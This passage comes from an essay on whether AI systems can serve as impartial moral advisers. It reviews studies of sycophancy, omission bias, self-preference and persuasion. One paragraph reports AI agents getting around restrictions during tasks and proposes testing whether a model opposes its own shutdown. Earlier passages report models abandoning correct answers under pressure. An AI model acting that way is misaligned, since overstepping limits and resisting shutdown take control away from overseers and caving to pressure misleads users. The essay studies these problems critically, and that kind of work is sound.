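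"Correct" here means the answer given in a published set of two-option moral questions. Before being put under pressure, the models chose that answer only 50.3 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. If someone had shuffled the answer key, the models would also be right half the time, and they would give up "right" and "wrong" answers at the same rate because the labels would mean nothing. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the models ignore the direction of the pressure or the key doesn't match the questions. Kim and Flanigan found much the same vulnerability on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, but the key could be wrong on those questions too.

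The experiment is better evidence of how often models give in. GPT-4o abandoned 13.1 per cent of its correct moral answers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2 per cent. According to *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), the more capable models can resist a majority but still give in when everyone else agrees. In Ruth's town, where everyone agrees that unpaid care isn't a cost, a model that gives in like this would be little use as an outside voice.

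### Wording, order and doing nothing

When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed a sentence from a story or changed an unimportant detail, such as the weather, 7.5 per cent of verdicts changed, about as many as when they repeated the question. When they retold the story in the third person, 27.3 per cent changed. Blame tended to shift from one party to both or to nobody, rather than to the other party.

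The models' verdicts also varied with instructions that had nothing to do with the conflict. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the separate message that sets up the conversation changed 22.5 per cent of verdicts, and asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent. Four models built to reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, were not much more consistent, changing 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the instructions changed. Their longer reasoning seems mainly to have given them more alternatives to switch between.

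Some of the sensitivity pushes answers in a clear direction. Cheung and colleagues compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. People tend to judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from doing nothing, and this omission bias was stronger in the models. In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues also found that the models, except GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that people didn't show this bias. A model that does might answer "no" both when Ruth asks whether to keep caring for her mother and when she asks whether to stop.

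*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, made up of 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying badly injured on the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it painlessly is waiting for the driver's word, and the model has to say whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model has to say whether to stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live will answer "no" and then "yes". A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, so the outcome it chooses depends on what will happen if the driver does nothing.

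| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |

In three families of open models, the larger model answered "no" to both versions of a question less often than the smaller one. But a model that rarely does this can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely recommended doing nothing in both versions, yet it recommended intervening both times in more than a fifth of the pairs.

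These figures are hard to interpret as rates of omission bias for two reasons. First, Lee and colleagues selected pairs on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. On a random sample from the larger pool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both versions in only 8.3 per cent of pairs, less than half its rate on the selected pairs. Second, "no" is the answer that leaves things alone in both versions, so the test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from the habit of answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues found.

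Lee and colleagues also tested four ways of improving the answers of eight models. Without any of them, the models answered "no" twice in 30.0 per cent of pairs on average. Telling the models to think step by step reduced this to 14.0 per cent, and making them state a moral principle before answering reduced it to 20.7 per cent. Some of the reduction came from models answering "yes" twice instead, but the share of consistent pairs also rose.

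Telling a model to imagine the case with the default reversed raised the rate of double "no"s to 56.7 per cent. This was the remedy that sounded best, since it is close to running the swap test on oneself. Lee and colleagues think it failed because the instruction first asked for a tentative answer, which the models then defended. If so, the reason is much the same as why the litigants in the Texas experiment did worse when they knew their side before reading the file. A judge should probably consider the reversed case before committing herself to an answer.

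### Favouring itself and other AI systems

Developers often use one language model to grade another's work, and the grader may prefer text like its own. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call this a well-studied concern and explain that a model may respond to a familiar style rather than to the content. They had used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite their stories, so they didn't use it as a judge. Sauter and Schirmer were less cautious. They used GPT-4o to write their variations, then tested OpenAI's models and others on them. This bias probably matters less when a model decides what a character should do than when it grades the writing.

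Suppose a human mediator and a chatbot each draft a settlement for Ruth and Daniel, and the same chatbot has to choose between the drafts. A tester can swap the authors' names without changing the drafts. If the chatbot's choice follows the names, it favours an author. *Beyond Sycophancy* found that models weighed identical content differently depending on its stated source, so labels can matter. If the names make no difference, the tester can rewrite the mediator's draft in the chatbot's usual style. If the chatbot now prefers that draft, it was responding to style. Firth wouldn't count a preference for a style as a particular interest, since a style can be described without naming anyone. The mediator would lose in either case, but hiding the names would fix only the first problem, and the second would require a different judge.

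An AI system that acts on its own could also act in its own favour. In 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that AI agents had got around restrictions while pursuing their tasks. It remains disputed whether any of these agents were protecting themselves or their goals, or were just completing the task by whatever means worked.

A swap test can reveal favouritism without settling that dispute. The tester describes a system that has made several costly mistakes and asks a model whether the company should shut it down. She identifies the system as the model itself in one version, a competitor's AI in another, and ordinary accounting software in a third. If the facts are otherwise the same and the model opposes the shutdown only when the system is itself, it shouldn't judge that question, whatever its motive.

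## Whether an artificial judge could take part in moral life

Suppose a system passed every swap test and had nothing to gain from the care bill. Ruth and Daniel could use it as an adviser, asking it what seems fair and then deciding for themselves. They could let it decide and agree in advance to pay whatever it says. Or they could treat it as a participant in the quarrel, one that gives reasons, answers objections and has to account for what it says.

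Impartiality matters most in a decision-maker, because the siblings give up their chance to reject a verdict that favours one of them. They would still want a way to appeal, because an impartial decision-maker can overlook Ruth's hours. An adviser can be useful without being impartial. Ruth's best friend takes her side, but Ruth can allow for that when she weighs the friend's advice. Participants don't need to be impartial at all. Ruth and Daniel are both partial, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them from arguing about their own mother. So engineers could make a system more impartial without bringing it any closer to being a participant.

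### Deferring to a better judge

Suppose the system recommends that Daniel pay 1,350 euros, and he pays only because of the recommendation. The philosopher Alison Hills thinks something is missing when people defer like this on moral questions. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) explains her view that we can learn from an authority that an act is wrong, but have to work out for ourselves why. Someone who doesn't understand the reason can't justify himself to others or deal reliably with a new case.

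For example, Ruth's mother may move to a flat with a walk-in shower and need thirty hours of help a month instead of fifty. At the agency's rate of 18 euros an hour, Ruth's work would then be worth 540 euros. The siblings would together bear 2,340 euros, and Daniel's half would fall from 1,350 to 1,170. He can work this out if he understood how the 1,350 was calculated, but if he remembers only the figure, he will go on paying 180 euros too much.

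Landes and colleagues report two further objections. Roger Crisp and Robert Howell argue that virtue takes practice, which people miss if they let someone else do their moral thinking. A man who becomes a vegan only because a philosopher friend tells him to may behave well without seeing what was wrong with eating meat. Iskra Fileva argues that we owe it to other people to use our own judgement. A community finds its moral mistakes because many people look for them, and those who always defer leave that work to others.

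Other philosophers, including Paulina Sliwa, defend taking moral advice on trust. Their case is strongest when we know that our own judgement is unreliable. Daniel has 450 euros a month at stake, and thinking harder may only help him find better arguments for keeping it. We think better of a judge who hands her brother's trial to a colleague, and she needs some moral understanding to see that she should. Hills's objection also concerns what deference does to Daniel, but Ruth needs the money and gets it whether or not he understands why he owes it.

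Both sides seem right about different things. Deference does little to make Daniel a better person, but it may do a great deal to protect Ruth from his bias. Daniel still has to choose an adviser, though, and he could consult three systems and defer to the one that recommends 900. He and Ruth can prevent this by agreeing on an adviser before either hears its answer. He can also pay the recommended amount now and try to understand the reasons later.

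### Advisers that ask questions

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai want software to help with moral understanding. In their example, a friend can tell you that it is raining, and you rely on his word, or he can point to the window so that you see for yourself. An "authority machine" is like the friend who tells you, because it tells a user to order the vegan pizza. An "inspiration machine" is like the friend who points, because it asks why someone might choose the pizza over the steak. The three authors count a change as moral enhancement only if it improves people's motives. Someone who behaves well only because an authority machine told him to is no better a person once he switches it off. He may also lose skills he had, as drivers who rely on navigation apps are slow to learn their way around.

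Another advantage of inspiration is that its source needn't understand the subject. In one of their examples, a biologist has a colleague who always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Daniel might similarly learn something from the question "Who drives her to the hospital?", even if the software that produced it understands nothing about hospitals.

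Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers favour the Socratic assistant, a design they proposed in 2020. It would supply facts, ask users what they mean by their words, and point out contradictions and likely biases. It would also suggest practical ways to carry out a decision, but leave the decision to the user. Their sample questions include "What makes you think that?" and "Is this your last reason?". If Daniel proposed equal shares in cash, Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would simply apply his rule, but the Socratic assistant might ask whether he would accept the rule if he were the one doing the fifty hours.

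Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, object that Lara and Deckers don't specify what kind of reasoning the assistant should follow. The omission matters because questions can steer people. "Are you sure you want the steak?" is close to an instruction, as Landes and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant that asked Daniel ten hard questions and Ruth none would be taking sides, even if it gave no verdict.

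Users may also defer to an adviser that gives them reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with 663 people in Britain. In one dilemma, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants rated what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one), then answered again after an AI recommended the selfish option. The AI followed its recommendation with plausible reasons for one group and a neutral summary of the story for another. Across these two groups, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9, and the reasons made no significant difference. A third group saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated, and moved about 7 points toward the altruistic option.

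Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. This may be too pessimistic. The plausible reasons in their experiment were mostly about the usefulness of another $100. Participants could have thought of that themselves, so they may have had little to learn from the reasons. The experiment also used a single message, whereas a Socratic assistant would keep asking questions. But it shows that adding reasons to a recommendation isn't enough to make people think them through.

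### Claims between people who are answerable

If an adviser only supplies arguments, it may not matter what kind of thing it is. Galatolo and colleagues point out that an argument's validity doesn't depend on its source, so a system can give valid moral advice without being a moral agent. But people also use moral language to make demands, apologise and forgive.

Stephen Darwall makes these exchanges central to morality in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You might point out that your pain is bad, which gives anyone who can stop it a reason to do so. Or you might demand that he get off. The demand gives him a different reason, which depends on your authority to make it and on his being answerable to you. Similarly, Ruth can tell Daniel that a different split would be better for everyone, or she can tell him that he owes her 450 euros. On Darwall's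 view, moral obligation consists of claims of the second sort. People can make such claims only on someone who can understand them and hold himself to them, and those who make them are answerable in turn.

This doesn't exclude outsiders, because Darwall thinks the whole moral community can hold people responsible. The informed stranger has no stake in the bill, but she may still tell Daniel that he owes Ruth money. If she accuses him carelessly, he can demand an apology, and she may feel ashamed or lose his respect. Although she has nothing to gain from the decision, some things matter to her. It is unclear whether anything matters to an artificial system.

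Suppose an artificial adviser's bad advice costs Ruth 450 euros a month for a year. When she complains, it produces a graceful apology. A person who apologises accepts blame and commits to doing better, but this system may have no record of the conversation tomorrow. Ruth can demand her money back from the company that sold the advice, whose managers can be ashamed and whose owners can lose money. If Darwall is right, her claim is against them, much as it would be if a shop had overcharged her because its scales were faulty.

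A defender of artificial participants could answer that being answerable requires less than this, and that a system may only need to keep a record of its verdicts, explain them, and change them when someone shows that they are wrong. Such a system would be giving reasons and answering objections, which many people don't do very well. But correcting a mistake isn't the same as accepting blame for it, and it is hard to see what blame would mean to a system if nothing could matter to it. An agent with lasting goals might have something to lose without having a stake in every dispute, just as human judges care about many things but have no stake in most of their cases.

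Ruth and Daniel may not want another participant anyway. A mediator is useful to them because she has no stake. Daniel can tell her that he is frightened about his daughter's medical bills, which he wouldn't admit to Ruth in the middle of a quarrel. Ruth may be more willing to believe this from someone who gains nothing by repeating it. The mediator doesn't have to demand anything or decide what is fair. The siblings still make their claims on each other, and she helps each state theirs and hear the other's.

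Software could do much of this work. If it helps Ruth to write "You owe me for those hours", the claim is still hers as long as she means it. A human mediator also promises to keep what she hears confidential, and the siblings can hold her to that. With software, they would need that promise from the company.

### What people trust and what persuades them

People often like the moral advice that language models give. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The New York Times's advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's,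 and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such findings with some skepticism.

One reason for caution is that raters may reward good writing. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to rate moral explanations by GPT-4 and by people. The raters did not know who had written each one, and GPT-4's scored higher on most measures. The human explanations came from undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's advantage to style.

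Raters can also share an adviser's mistakes. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) gives the analogy of a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would reproduce their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so its perfect predictions wouldn't show that it could do mathematics. Similarly, in the town where unpaid care doesn't count as a cost, an adviser that recommended 900 euros each would get excellent ratings.

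Low ratings are no better as evidence of bad judgement. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read advice, attributed to either human experts or artificial advisers, about whether to kill one person to save several. They trusted the artificial advisers less even when the advice was identical, and expected to disagree with them more in future. They also distrusted advisers of both kinds who recommended killing as a means to save others, as when a parent smothers a crying baby. Participants' disagreement with the advice didn't fully explain their lower trust in utilitarian advisers. This distrust may be a reasonable response to what the advice suggests about an adviser's character, but it doesn't show that the advice was wrong.

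Distrust doesn't seem to protect people from influence, either. In another experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett, 189 people read the same AI-written advice, attributed to either ChatGPT or a human philosopher. They rated the philosopher more trustworthy, but the advice influenced them equally under either name. In a further experiment with 490 people, some first saw the AI give ridiculous advice, such as daily interpretive dance for a team whose members weren't doing their share. These people rated the AI far lower than the others did, but its later advice about a moral dilemma influenced them about as much.

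In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on a much larger scale, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a written conversation with either an AI or a person who argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI by 21.3 pence.

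AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable.

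These systems were advocates, because the researchers told them which side to argue. A good advocate can argue either side. If one persuades a thousand people that Daniel owes 900 euros and another thousand that he owes 1,350, at least half of them believe something false. So persuasiveness can't show that an adviser has good judgement, and it makes the adviser's mistakes more harmful.

### One adviser for millions

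Suppose human advisers misjudge one family quarrel in ten and a language model misjudges one in twenty. In 10,000 quarrels, the human advisers would make 1,000 mistakes and the model 500. But the human advisers' mistakes may be scattered over all kinds of families, while nearly all of the model's may concern people who, like Ruth, do unpaid work.

The comparison also changes if families ask for a second and third opinion. If each family consults three human advisers who err independently and follows the majority, the majority will be wrong for 2.8 per cent of families, or 280. Asking the same model three times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* treats consistency as an uncontroversial requirement for a moral adviser, but consistency also makes the model's errors harder to avoid. Human advisers aren't fully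 independent, though, especially if they come from the same town.

Developers can correct a model's mistake for everyone at once, which is much faster than retraining thousands of mediators. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and people often notice mistakes because two advisers disagree. If most families consult the same model, they will have fewer disagreements to learn from, so Fileva's objection to deference is stronger here than when one man follows a friend's advice.

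An update can also change the advice everyone gets without anyone arguing for the change. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. The paper suggests that a model may pick up a moral leaning from what people write and reinforce it through the advice it gives. Other possible explanations are that more logical models handle moral arithmetic more easily than rights, or that developers' views affect the advice. If Ruth asks about the care bill again next year and gets a different answer, she won't be able to tell which of these caused the change, or whether the new answer rests on a better argument.
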